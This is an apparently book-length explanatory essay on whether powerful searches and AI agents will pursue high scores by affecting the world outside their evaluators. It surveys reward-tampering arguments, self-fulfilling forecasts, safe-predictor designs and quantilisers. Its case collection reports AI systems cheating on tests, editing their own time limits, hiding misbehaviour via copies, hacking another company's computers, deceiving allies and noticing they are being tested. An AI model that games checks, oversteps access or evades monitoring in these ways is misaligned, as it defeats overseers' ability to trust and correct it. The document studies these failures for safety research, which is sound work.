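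The question makes the choice of answer depend on its effects. The quality of an answer to "How do I get the most paperclips?" depends on what would happen if someone followed it, so a model that looks for the best answer selects it for its predicted effects, as Christiano's second call to Opt does. The amount requested also matters. If the owner had asked for one box of paperclips by tomorrow, ordering a box online would have been about as good as any answer could be, and a swarm of programs would have improved on it little.

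The story is more convincing about the first program than about what follows, because many hastily written scripts would have to work before they became dangerous together. Veedrac also grants that the owner can easily decline to run the program, though this might be harder if a clever agent were trying to get it run. That protection depends on somebody reading the code first, and many people now use coding tools that run a model's code without waiting for anyone to read it.

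### When outcomes return to training

A search can also come to depend on the world through the people who choose between versions of it. Suppose the delivery firm makes 20 versions of its solver, uses each for a week and keeps the one with the best customer reviews. None of the versions represents customers, but one happens to deliver first to the streets where people write the most reviews, so it wins. If the firm then makes 20 variations of the winner and repeats the contest, its solver will get better at pleasing reviewers, and everyone else may wait longer for their parcels. This requires outputs that affect the world, a measurement of the results, and a person or process that uses the measurement to choose which version to keep.

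Training can also turn the search into a different kind of system. In a comment on *Two senses of “optimizer”*, Hubinger agreed with Skalse that a system which only solves problems won't generally rewrite itself into one that steers the world. But a training procedure can make that change from outside. Hubinger thought it very likely that training would often produce a solver early on and later an agent, meaning a system that searches for what action it should take. Skalse agreed with the whole comment.

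The choice of x presumably comes to depend on its effects in the world only if this improves performance in training. Modelling its surroundings doesn't help a system trained only on linear programs, but it does help one trained to complete long tasks on a real computer. Hubinger added that a solver can cause trouble without becoming an agent, because every search has an objective and training may give it the wrong one.

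Other commenters argued about where the feedback comes from. One suggested that if it comes from inside the computer, training can favour only states of the computer. Another pointed out that a network in training has its correct answers stored outside the part meant to do the work, and might try to reach them. A program that keeps shortening a travelling salesman's route on a given map has no such store. Worley replied that computers are part of the real world too, but that isn't enough to meet the causal test, because a stored answer lies on a path from x to the score only if x can change it or read it.

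### The goal or the signal

Many AI systems learn what people want from a reward signal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced enough learner would have reason to interfere with that signal. Suppose the designers send a large reward whenever they like the state of the world, and leave the learner to work out what they like. The learner may conclude that they like the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute this, since the reward arrived every time.

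If a planner at the delivery firm learns from its daily ledger figure, there are two theories of how it earns points. They could come from good deliveries, or from whatever number is in the ledger. On an ordinary day both theories predict the same score, so the planner can tell them apart only by experiment, for example by getting someone to enter a false figure.

Suppose good deliveries earn 90 points a day, the ledger accepts figures up to 1,000, and the planner gives the second theory a 1% chance. The experiment takes a day, so the planner gives up 90 points to run it. If the second theory is right, each later day brings an extra 910 points. With 300 days left, the expected gain is 0.01 × 300 × 910, or 2,730 points, so the experiment is well worth doing. With five days left, the expected gain is about 46 points, so the planner does better to keep delivering parcels.

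In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen discusses the argument's six assumptions and when each might fail.

| Assumption about the agent | Where it may fail |
|---|---|
| It thinks up explanations of its surroundings at least as well as people do | Narrow tasks, where it can earn reward without asking where reward comes from |
| It understands what learning costs and brings, and acts on that | Very cautious agents, or agents that stay close to imitating people |
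| It isn't strongly biased against the theory that the signal is the goal | An agent that has seen only chess boards |
| It can test the two theories cheaply | Short-sighted agents, or agents that have stopped learning |
| It can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out, given enough possible actions | An agent sealed in a box together with its operator |
| It can beat weaker opponents if winning is possible | Systems that aren't advanced enough |

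The chess example shows why the third assumption matters. "The world is a chess board and winning earns points" is a much shorter theory than one that includes the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records who won. An agent that knows only chess may never consider the longer theory. Cohen replies that most useful work happens in the real world, so developers will want agents that model it, and those agents will easily describe the memory cell.

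Turner's view that trained systems needn't aim for their score would, if correct, also undercut the argument. Cohen answers objections of this kind by imagining an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a long series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to spend its early attempts finding out what earns points. He argues that an agent that can do this in a game will at least consider doing it elsewhere, and will find that it works there too.

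That is a good reply for agents that keep learning from reward while they work, but it is weaker for a system that receives rewards only in training, because such a system has nothing left to experiment on once training ends. Cohen accepts that the argument fails if learning stops, but doubts that many developers would give up the benefits of continued learning.

The argument also applies to two common precautions. Cohen says that if the designers give the agent a fixed formula for calculating reward from its observations, the incentive just moves from the reward to the observations. If a person must approve each action, the agent has to find actions that look harmless, which it would probably have needed to do anyway.

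Cohen adds up what he considers generous estimates of humanity's chances of escaping such an agent and gets 61%, which leaves at least a 39% chance of catastrophe. That total includes only 10% for the possibility that every dangerously advanced agent run by incautious developers happens to break one of the six assumptions. These figures are one researcher's judgements, but readers who doubt them can still use the table. A designer can block this argument by making sure that one assumption fails, though other routes to catastrophe may remain.

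### A forecast that can cause a bank run

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, even though a forecaster seems to have no need to act on the world. Suppose a service publishes a forecast x, between 0 and 1, of the chance that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Some customers read the forecast, and the higher it is, the more of them withdraw. The true chance of a run is 0.1 + 0.8x.

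The service scores its forecaster by squared error, which is (1 − x)² if the run happens and x² if it doesn't. Weighting each by its chance gives an expected error of 0.1 + 0.6x − 0.6x². Lower error is better, so the objective f(x) is the negative of the expected error.

| Published forecast | True chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.154 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
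| 0.9 | 82% | 0.154 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.10 |

A forecast of 0.5 is the only one that matches the actual chance of a run once everyone has read it. But it also has the highest expected error, because an even chance is the hardest to predict. Forecasts of 0 and 1 score best because they push customers towards making one outcome close to certain. The two tie, so a maximiser may publish either, and publishing 1 makes a run 90% likely.

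Under the stronger form of the conservative assumption, the service should plan for a forecast of 1. With slightly different numbers, it should do so under the weaker form too. If a forecast of 1 made a run 95% likely, its expected error would fall to 0.05, and a maximiser would choose that forecast and so cause a bank run, because a run it causes is easy to predict.

Now suppose the service trains its forecaster only on old records, from a time when nobody published forecasts and there was a 10% chance of a run. The best forecast for those records is 0.1. Publishing it raises the chance to 18%, so the forecast is too low, but training didn't select it for its effect on customers. The records were complete before training began, so the forecast couldn't affect its score by changing what customers did.

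If the service retrains on what happened after it published 0.1, its new forecast is 0.18, and publishing that raises the chance of a run to 24.4%. Further rounds of retraining bring the forecast closer to 0.5, the self-consistent forecast, while choosing forecasts by how accurate they prove after publication leads to 0 or 1. Retraining gives more honest forecasts, but in this example it still makes a run five times as likely as when nobody published a forecast.

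Byrnes has suggested that even using a fixed set of records may not prevent this. In another comment on *Two senses of “optimizer”*, he wrote that once a powerful system trained on stored data had worked out that it was an AI, it might hypothesise that its own operations affect the data it receives, for example through stray radio signals. If it relied on certain plausible rules of thumb for making predictions, it could then start to choose predictions for their later effects. Byrnes said he was not very confident about any of this.

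The causal test can miss his scenario, because the designer's diagram may correctly have no arrow from the predictions to the data even though the system's own model of the world mistakenly includes one. Cohen and Hutter's argument about imitators is a reason to think this mistake is unlikely, but nobody has shown that real training always finds the simplest explanation.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

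In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to turn the idea of training on fixed records into a complete design. They describe a system that estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed body of data. Most of the data take the form "this person said that", with a source and a date. When someone writes about wanting power, the predictor treats the text as a fact about the writer to be explained, and doesn't learn to continue it.

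The central requirement is *consequence-invariant* training, in which nothing in the objective, the updates or the choice between versions may favour a predictor because of the effects its answers would have. This rules out the delivery firm's contest between 20 solvers and reinforcement learning that rewards future effects. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. Developers may later add the actual outcomes to the data for a new training run, but they may not use them to select the predictor that caused them.

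Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. Roughly, training must treat two possible futures alike if they are equally likely beforehand and relabelling one as the other leaves the past unchanged. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance of moving up equals the published forecast if the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in this range is correct, so the predictor could use its choice of forecast to steer the number. To bring the number to 5 from any starting point, it would have to push upwards at both 3 and −3. A predictor with the required symmetry can't do this, because if it pushes upwards at 3, it must push downwards equally hard at −3. But it could still steer the number towards 0, since the symmetry leaves 0 where it is.

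At the bank, the predictor would answer questions of the form "If we publish this forecast, how likely is a run?" A separate program, which people can inspect, would look for a forecast that stays correct when published, and would find 0.5. If several forecasts passed, the program would choose between them by an openly stated rule, such as picking the one with the least expected harm. A *guardrail* would then compare publishing with staying silent. If the chance of a run under silence is 10%, publishing 0.5 raises the odds ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1, and a cautious guardrail would withhold the forecast. This comparison assumes that silence is safer, which may be wrong if customers are used to a daily forecast, because a missing one might alarm them more than a bad one.

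The main theorem concerns predictors that training might produce by accident. It sorts all possible predictors into groups whose members have about the same training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

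If we assume that C has a limit, the proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether C and R are both small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training favours those errors. They admit that neither number can be calculated directly in practice. They also have to assume that a perfectly honest predictor behind the guardrail would be safe enough over a series of answers, since many small risks that each pass the guardrail could add up to a large one.

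Their illustration is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If each misjudgement had an independent chance of 1%, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The caveat matters because one mistaken belief can produce all of these errors. A guardrail that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless might pass all 10,000 messages. A mistake of that kind could be quite common among trained systems even if nothing in training favoured harm.

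They answer several objections about the routes in this section. One is that a system trained to reduce its errors would learn to make the world more predictable, as the bank forecaster does. They reply that the current training run never rewards this, because its data are already fixed. Another is that a hidden planner might arise inside the predictor anyway. They reply that to do harm it would have to maintain the same rare pattern of coordinated errors, or reveal itself in the explanations the design requires for some answers. They concede that the predictor might hold beliefs it can't put into words, which those explanations would never reveal.

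The work is still a set of requirements for a design, without a finished method for labelling the data. Bengio and colleagues say the mathematical form of consequence-invariance is hard to check by watching how a system behaves. Their guarantee also covers only dangers that arise inside the predictor. Someone could write a program that queries the predictor for how many paperclips each of a million plans would produce, then carries out the best plan. Even if all the predictor's answers were honest, the program would still choose the plan for its effects on the world.

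## What strong searches have been observed to do

A diagram can show a path from a plan through the world to its score, but we have to look at what searches have done to learn whether they use it. A search found an *intended solution* if it scored well by doing what its designers wanted. Otherwise it found an evaluator exploit or a world route. Cases where the evaluator worked perfectly but the designers had chosen the wrong thing to score count here as evaluator exploits, because the search gained nothing from changing the world outside the evaluator.

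### Circuits that used their surroundings

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to design a circuit that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 without a clock. His program loaded random designs onto a reconfigurable chip, measured how well each one worked, kept the best, and made altered copies of them for the next round. After a few thousand rounds, it found a circuit that worked and used only 100 cells. Some of these cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them, and also when he moved it to a different part of the chip.

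The circuit was an intended solution, because it did tell the tones apart. But it relied on physical details of one chip that an engineer would have avoided using. A search that scored its designs in a simplified software model couldn't have found it, because the model would have left those details out.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, with a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second. They left out capacitors, which normally set the frequency, to force an unusual design. The score rewarded any output, then the right frequency, then steadiness. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its signal jumping between frequencies.

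The circuit had become a radio receiver. Its printed tracks acted as an aerial, and it amplified radio waves from nearby computers. The evaluator sampled only two milliseconds, or 50 cycles of the wave that Bird and Layzell wanted, and the amplified waves were steady enough over that time to score well.

The radio was an evaluator exploit. It used waves from computers outside the evaluator but changed nothing there, since the computers would have given off the same waves without the circuit. In a causal diagram, the arrow runs from the computers to the circuit, while a world route needs an arrow from the circuit to something outside the evaluator. Even so, a designer who drew the diagram beforehand would probably have left out the computers.

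### A collection of 26 surprises

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 cases, drawn from the work of more than 100 researchers, in which AI systems surprised the people who built or studied them. Researchers described 16 of them first-hand for the collection, and the rest come from papers, interviews and other public accounts. They mostly left out staged tests of whether a model will deceive or threaten people. By the definitions used here, roughly nine of the cases are intended solutions, 15 are evaluator exploits and two are close to world routes.

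In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, an AI player found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept crashing and catching fire and never finished the race, but it scored 20% more on average than human players. Another AI player, trained inside a neural network's imitation of the game Doom, found movements that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting, which a player can't do in the real game.

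In a third case, people watched videos of a robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people were the evaluator, so this is closer to Plan B's trick than to Plan C's.

A solution that does what its designers intended can also do harm. An AI controller for a fusion reactor held the plasma steady, as asked, but used coils meant for another purpose. This strained the machine so much that the physicists asked the team not to do it again. Like the delivery firm's Plan E, the controller did well on every scored measure while doing badly on something that wasn't scored.

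One of the two cases that come close to world routes is a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, got a hired worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep robots off a website. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model chose to lie and claimed to have a vision impairment. The route was largely the testers' work, since they had suggested hiring someone, provided the account and typed the messages. News reports made it sound like the model's own scheme.

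The other case is The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine learning experiments and writes papers about them. Each run of its code had a two-hour limit. When one experiment took too long, the system edited its own code to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, its program relaunched itself repeatedly until it crashed. This is a small version of what Bostrom imagined, a search that gives itself more computing power. But the system affected only the computer it was already using, and the researchers found these attempts easy to spot. They report that such things happened "occasionally" while the system produced hundreds of papers, but they don't give a rate.

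### Does common sense prevent exploits?

The boat-racing player had no information beyond its game. Newer systems often build on *foundation models*, large networks trained on much of the internet, which capture some of what people mean by "win the race". Dharna and colleagues conclude that this common sense has not ended the exploits and can make a search better at finding them.

One example comes from NetHack, a dungeon game. Researchers trained an AI player using a language model's judgements about what looks like progress. Its task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The player was scored as succeeding in 40% of games, far more than anyone expected. When the researchers looked at how it played, they found that it stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which make every monster look like a different one from moment to moment.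 Eventually a monster next to it looked like the Oracle, and the scoring program counted that as success. Earlier methods had not found this trick, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored the game more effectively.

In another experiment, one language model wrote programming puzzles and a second labelled the skills each puzzle required. The aim was to cover as many combinations of skills as possible. In a trial that began with only three example puzzles, the first model started adding comments that listed skills the code didn't use, and the second model included those skills in its labels. The researchers stopped this by hiding the comments from the labeller. The comments worked almost like Plan C's note, and hiding them was almost the same repair as removing the notes field. But here the reader was the evaluator itself, which makes this an evaluator exploit.

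A case from Minecraft, a building game, gives some support to the opposing view. An AI player trained on videos of people found a way to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. This earned the reward for the item, but the player couldn't use the item to make anything else. A version trained only on the opening minutes of human games, in which people reliably craft basic tools, avoided the trick. Dharna and colleagues suggest that once a player knows how to reach the larger, later rewards, it avoids the shortcut because it doesn't lead to them.

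The results from the two games are consistent once we consider how the trick affected the player's total score. In Minecraft, using it meant missing later rewards, so a player that knew the proper method scored more by playing honestly. In NetHack, the trick earned the full score. Common sense can therefore protect against exploits that score worse than honest play, but these cases give little reason to expect it to protect against exploits that score well.

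### How the result declines as the search gets stronger

Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally trained a language model too hard against a program that scored text for positive sentiment. The program apparently gave weddings very high scores. The model steered the story to a wedding party for every prompt tested, and in at least one case it broke off the story and began a new one about a wedding.

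In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how this kind of decline develops. They used a large scoring model in place of human judges because asking people to judge every answer would have been slow. They trained smaller models to imitate the large one, used a small model's scores to choose a language model's answers, and then scored those answers with the large model. The small model's scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

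In the simplest version, the language model writes n answers and the search keeps the one that the small model scores highest. Gao and his colleagues found that the gain in the large model's score was close to d(α − βd), where d measures how far the chosen answers differ from the model's ordinary ones, α is how fast the answers improve at first, and β is how fast errors reduce that improvement as d grows. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain is largest at d = 2 and falls back to zero at d = 4. Since d² grows roughly with the logarithm of n, the gain peaks when the search chooses among about 150 answers and is gone by about 24 million.

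In 2024 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a similar decline in methods that train a model on human preferences without a separate scoring model. In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues found that combining several scoring models greatly reduced the decline. All of this is good evidence that stronger searches exploit imperfect evaluators more, but it is not evidence about world routes, because no answer in these experiments could gain anything by affecting the world.

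### Mathematics with a literal f(x)

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve comes close to being a powerful search that is given f(x) and asked for the best x. A language model writes and modifies programs, an evaluator runs and scores each one, and the system builds on those with the highest scores. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of it on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved slightly on the best known result in 23 of them, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight.

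One problem given to AlphaEvolve was to place as many points as possible on a 64 by 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. The best known arrangement had 110 points. Other researchers suspected that 112 were possible but had not managed it in many months. With some hints from its users about what a good arrangement looks like, AlphaEvolve found one with 112 in a few days. This is clearly an intended solution, since anyone can count the points and test every set of three.

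Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of solving the problem. Some loopholes arose because the evaluator checked a condition at only some of the points where it had to hold. Others arose because it relied on a cheap language model that made mistakes.

Georgiev and colleagues therefore had to design some scores defensively. In one problem, the goal was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. A computer rounds numbers, so it can only check that the distances are nearly equal, and a search can make them look that way by moving some corners very close together or very far apart. The score penalised this by dividing the error by the square of the shortest side. AlphaEvolve then found polygons with three equidistant corners, but none with four. In another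 problem, several cylinders all had to touch one another. Rounding can make almost parallel cylinders seem to touch at a great distance, so the evaluator accepted only contacts inside a box 100 units wide.

An earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, found more drastic exploits. Alex Novikov, who worked on it, told Dharna and colleagues that the evaluator compared each program's output with a stored correct answer. FunSearch produced a program that found this answer in memory and changed it to make the task easier. One commenter on Skalse's post had feared that a system might reach correct answers stored outside the part meant to do the work, as this program did. This is still an evaluator exploit, because the stored answer was part of the evaluator.

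AlphaEvolve's scoring may also have favoured programs that acted outside the evaluator. For most problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that ran their own searches, and scored each program by the best object it could find in a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. A program that gained control of more processors could have found a better object in that time. So although the problems were mathematical, the scores depended partly on the machine. But the loopholes that Georgiev and colleagues list are all flaws in scoring, and none involves taking over hardware. Perhaps no program could have reached more processors, or perhaps ordinary improvements were much easier to find.

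They aimed to report every problem they tried, including those they attempted only briefly, so their record is much more informative than a list of surprises. It shows that a search with a literal f(x) can do a great deal of useful work and still exploit its evaluator often enough that people have to guard against it. They don't say how many runs contained an exploit, though, so readers can't calculate a rate.

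### A language model that cheated on its test

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task the model got information about hidden tests, and in another it recovered hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

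The result depends heavily on how METR counts these runs.

| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose, for example, that a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks. It solves four honestly, cheats on ten and fails the other six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. Excluding the cheating gives 40%, but from only half as many attempts. When METR excluded cheating, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks. Long tasks were already scarce, with only five of the 228 in METR's collection taking 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before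 it*. METR doesn't consider the results from any of the three ways of counting robust.

The cheating METR describes is evaluator exploitation, since the model targeted the tests and didn't need to change any person or machine outside them. It is also some evidence against Shah's hope that models that understand people better will game their scores less. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably understands instructions better than the models of a few years ago, and it cheated more. But METR publishes no rate, and says that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can also influence how much a model cheats. The models also differ in size, training and much else, so comparing them can't show which difference was responsible.

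OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI noticed and reported such incidents, because this suggests OpenAI would notice worse ones too. METR added that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

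### Actions on other people's computers

The clearest case so far of a search acting on the world is an incident from July 2026. During an OpenAI test of hacking skills, AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

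This counts as a world route because the agents acted on another company's computers to improve their score, much as the machine in the Riemann story acts on the world during its search to do better at its task.

The evidence is weaker than the number of agents suggests. The 700 participants were in contact, so their actions are closer to one event than to 700 separate ones. The roughly 500 agents that didn't join weren't independent observations either. The test also asked the agents to show hacking skills, so attacking a real company was closer to their assigned task than it would be to a delivery planner's. The incident does establish that a search can act on the world in this way in practice, which matters more for the planning rule than for a forecast.

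The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate is probably between about 5% and 14%. At a rate of 8%, a developer who watched ten runs would have a 43% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions. However, an unsanctioned action is a world route only if the agent took it for the sake of its task or score, and the count alone doesn't show that.

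All these agents had tools, and many had some way to reach the internet, so it is unclear how much their behaviour shows about a search that simply returns an x. The delivery solver returns one plan and stops, but an agent acts many times and uses what it learns from each action, so it can affect the world before anyone scores its final result.

We could treat an agent's whole sequence of actions as a single x, but then the only way to score x may be to carry it out. A solver that calculates scores from a map can consider a harmful plan without harming anyone, but an agent that learns by trial and error may do harm while it is still looking for the best plan. So the incidents are evidence about whether strong searches act on the world once they have a way to do so, but they don't show that a bare search for x has one. They still matter a great deal in practice, because developers now give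 many of their strongest models the tools that the delivery solver lacks.

### Strong searches that stayed within their problem

Firms use linear-programming and SAT solvers every day on problems that no person could solve by hand, and there is no well-known case of a solver taking over another computer to finish sooner. Chess programs have been much stronger than any person for many years, and none is known to have shut down other programs on its computer to free up memory.

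In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move turned out to be brilliant, and professionals now study moves of this kind. Designers therefore can't recognise exploits by their strangeness, because a move that looks like an error or a trick can be an intended solution.

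Mario Krenn's program for designing quantum optics experiments also produced a result that seemed impossible at first. Krenn expected the available equipment to entangle light particles in at most nine dimensions, but the program found a way to reach ten. The result was valid and led to a new line of research.

Games that involve other people are a less clean example. The poker program Libratus sometimes bet around 10,000 dollars when only 100 were at stake, which forced its opponents into very hard decisions. Meta's program Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. It was designed not to lie about its plans, but it would stop answering an ally it was about to let down. Afterwards it often apologised and claimed to have seen the ally's message too late, and the ally often forgave it. The designers had made Cicero's score depend on other players' beliefs,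 because that is how Diplomacy works. Cicero influenced those beliefs, including in a way that its designers had tried to rule out, but it did so within the game.

Blind selection can sometimes produce even a simple game program that wins by affecting something outside the game. A 2020 collection by Joel Lehman and colleagues includes a program that evolved to play a version of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. It made moves so far away that its opponents' programs ran out of memory trying to represent the board, crashed and lost. This required no model of computer memory, because evolution kept whatever won. Whether this is a world route depends on whether the opponents' programs count as part of the evaluator.

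A chess program could conceivably do something similar. Suppose its training favours search methods that win more games, and one method uses so much memory that the operating system closes other programs. The chess program would then have more memory, search further and win more often. There is no known case of this, and a programmer could prevent it by limiting the program's memory.

Solvers and game engines became superhuman without acting on the world, which shows that power alone is not enough to make a search do so. Their record doesn't refute the weaker form of the conservative assumption, that a search will act on the world if it has a route for doing so. Most of these programs had no such route, so both supporters and critics of the assumption would have expected this result.

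### Which cases people hear about

The published cases don't show how common exploits are. Dharna and colleagues chose theirs for being surprising, and researchers tend to remember a boat that circles in a lagoon better than the many that finish the race. If one training run in 10,000 ends in a memorable exploit, a million runs will produce about 100. A field in which half of all runs go wrong could also report 100 if researchers wrote down only the most memorable ones.

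Exploits can also be underreported. A team that finds a loophole usually fixes it, runs the experiment again and publishes only the second result. Some exploits also look like success, which gives people less reason to check how the system got its score. The NetHack player seemed to have a record score until the researchers looked at its games, and the radio seemed to be an excellent oscillator until somebody connected an oscilloscope.

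Routes that act on the world are probably harder to overlook once they affect other people, because those people may complain. Subtler ones, such as a note that slightly misleads an operator, could go unnoticed for years. Evidence that solvers behave well is also thin, because people rarely publish papers about ordinary results, such as a scheduling program producing a flight schedule.

This makes the collections of stories nearly useless for forecasting, and the studies that count every attempt much more valuable. The planning rule requires less evidence, because one convincing exploit is enough to show a designer that exploits of that kind are possible. The designer can then close the loophole if that is easy to do.

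### Why simple models can't settle it

Extreme optimisation would be safer to study in a toy model than in the world, but most toy models leave out the thing in dispute. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson illustrate this with a rocket in *Extinction Risks from AI*. Alice is sure her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob objects that it is pointing at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test Bob's objection, however accurate the rest of it is.

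They apply this to the claim that virtually any goal, if pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, but take no position on whether it is true. The argument they examine is that people can't specify their values perfectly, and an imperfect goal gives a powerful agent reasons to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource. According to the argument, enough disruption would kill everyone, and restrictions on the agent will fail because there are so many ways around them.

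A model has to include each of these mechanisms before it can be used to test the argument. Helping and harming people can't be two buttons labelled "help" and "harm", because that leaves out the difficulty of specifying values. The agent must be able to change or dismantle almost anything around it, and some outcomes must represent human extinction. CoastRunners doesn't meet this last requirement, because its burning boat doesn't represent the fate of humanity.

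The model must also allow at least one way around restrictions. For example, it could contain other people or organisations that react flexibly to what the agent does, as opponents do in Diplomacy, or it could let the agent copy itself, interfere with the restrictions, or do things that its designers hadn't foreseen. The model's designers must at least have tried to represent the real world reasonably well.

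For a rigorous answer, experts would also have to find a strategy for each goal and prove that it is close to the best possible. They can do this for simple games, including some kinds of poker, but not for anything like the real world. Each of the other conditions complicates the model and so makes such a proof harder. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the danger, if there is one, may be undetectable with current scientific methods.

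Superhuman Go programs provide little evidence about the conservative assumption. A Go board contains no operators, bank accounts or spare computers, so we can't observe whether a search would use them. But this reasoning doesn't justify dismissing all reassuring evidence. If we call every model in which the search behaves well too simple, and treat every bad result as a warning, no observation could count against the assumption.

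A narrower question, whether stronger searches use world routes more often, is easier to test because it doesn't require a model of human extinction. The test needs a task, a person or machine outside the evaluator, a way for the search to influence that person or machine, and a way for the search to discover that doing so would raise its score.

Such an experiment could use the delivery firm. In one version, the operator never sees the notes field. In a second, the operator reads the notes, but a program fills in the ledger, so a misleading note can't change the figure. In a third, a misleading note can raise the figure, as with Plan C. The experimenters would give all three versions to an ordinary solver, to a model trained only to imitate people, and to models of increasing strength trained to get high scores. They would publish the result of every run.

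The second version shows how often misleading notes appear by accident or out of habit. If stronger models write many more of them in the third version than in the second, they are choosing plans for their effect on the operator, which supports the forecast behind the conservative assumption. If Shah is right, the difference should shrink as models get better at understanding what people want. If formal problems are safe, a solver that calculates scores from the map alone should produce no more misleading notes in the third version than in the first. The experimenters would need about 200 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 8%.

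The hardest part would be keeping the models from recognising the test. In 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had to find a sentence about pizza toppings hidden among unrelated documents. It found the sentence and added that somebody might have put it there to test whether it was paying attention. METR likewise saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment.

Selection can produce a similar result without reasoning. In a 2001 experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, researchers tested self-copying computer programs in isolation and removed any that copied themselves faster than their parents. The programs evolved to detect the test and stop copying until it was over.

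If the strongest models wrote the fewest misleading notes, they may have understood what the firm wanted, or they may have known that someone was watching. The experimenters could reduce this doubt by hiding the same opportunity in a model's ordinary work, using a duplicate ledger that no driver follows.

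## What can be built under the assumption, and what it costs

The weaker form of the conservative assumption still lets a designer build useful systems. The delivery firm, for example, can run a maximiser once it has corrected the rounding error and removed the notes field. Under the stronger form, the firm must also ensure that even the worst top-scoring plan is tolerable, or take the final choice away from the search.

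### Picking at random from the better answers

One way to take the choice away is to pick at random. Jessica Taylor's design for this is the *quantiliser*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. It needs a fraction q and a *base distribution*, the spread of outputs that an ordinary, trusted source would produce. At the delivery firm, the source could be a human dispatcher. With q = 0.01, the firm would collect 10,000 plans of the kind the dispatcher writes, score them, keep the best 100 and pick one of those at random.

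If harm is never negative, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. To prove this, let D(x) be the probability that the base distribution produces x, and Q(x) the probability that the quantiliser does. The quantiliser never produces outputs below the top fraction q. Outputs within that fraction keep their relative frequencies, but their probabilities now have to add up to 1 instead of q, so each becomes D(x)/q, or less for an output on the boundary. Therefore Q(x) ≤ D(x)/q for every x. If h(x) is the harm that x does, the quantiliser's expected harm is the sum of Q(x)h(x), which is at most 1/q times the sum of D(x)h(x), the expected harm of the base distribution.

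Suppose one in a million of the dispatcher's plans does serious harm. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a harmful plan, even if every harmful plan scores in the top 1%. A maximiser has no such bound, because if a harmful plan has the highest score, the maximiser returns it every time, however rarely the dispatcher would write it.

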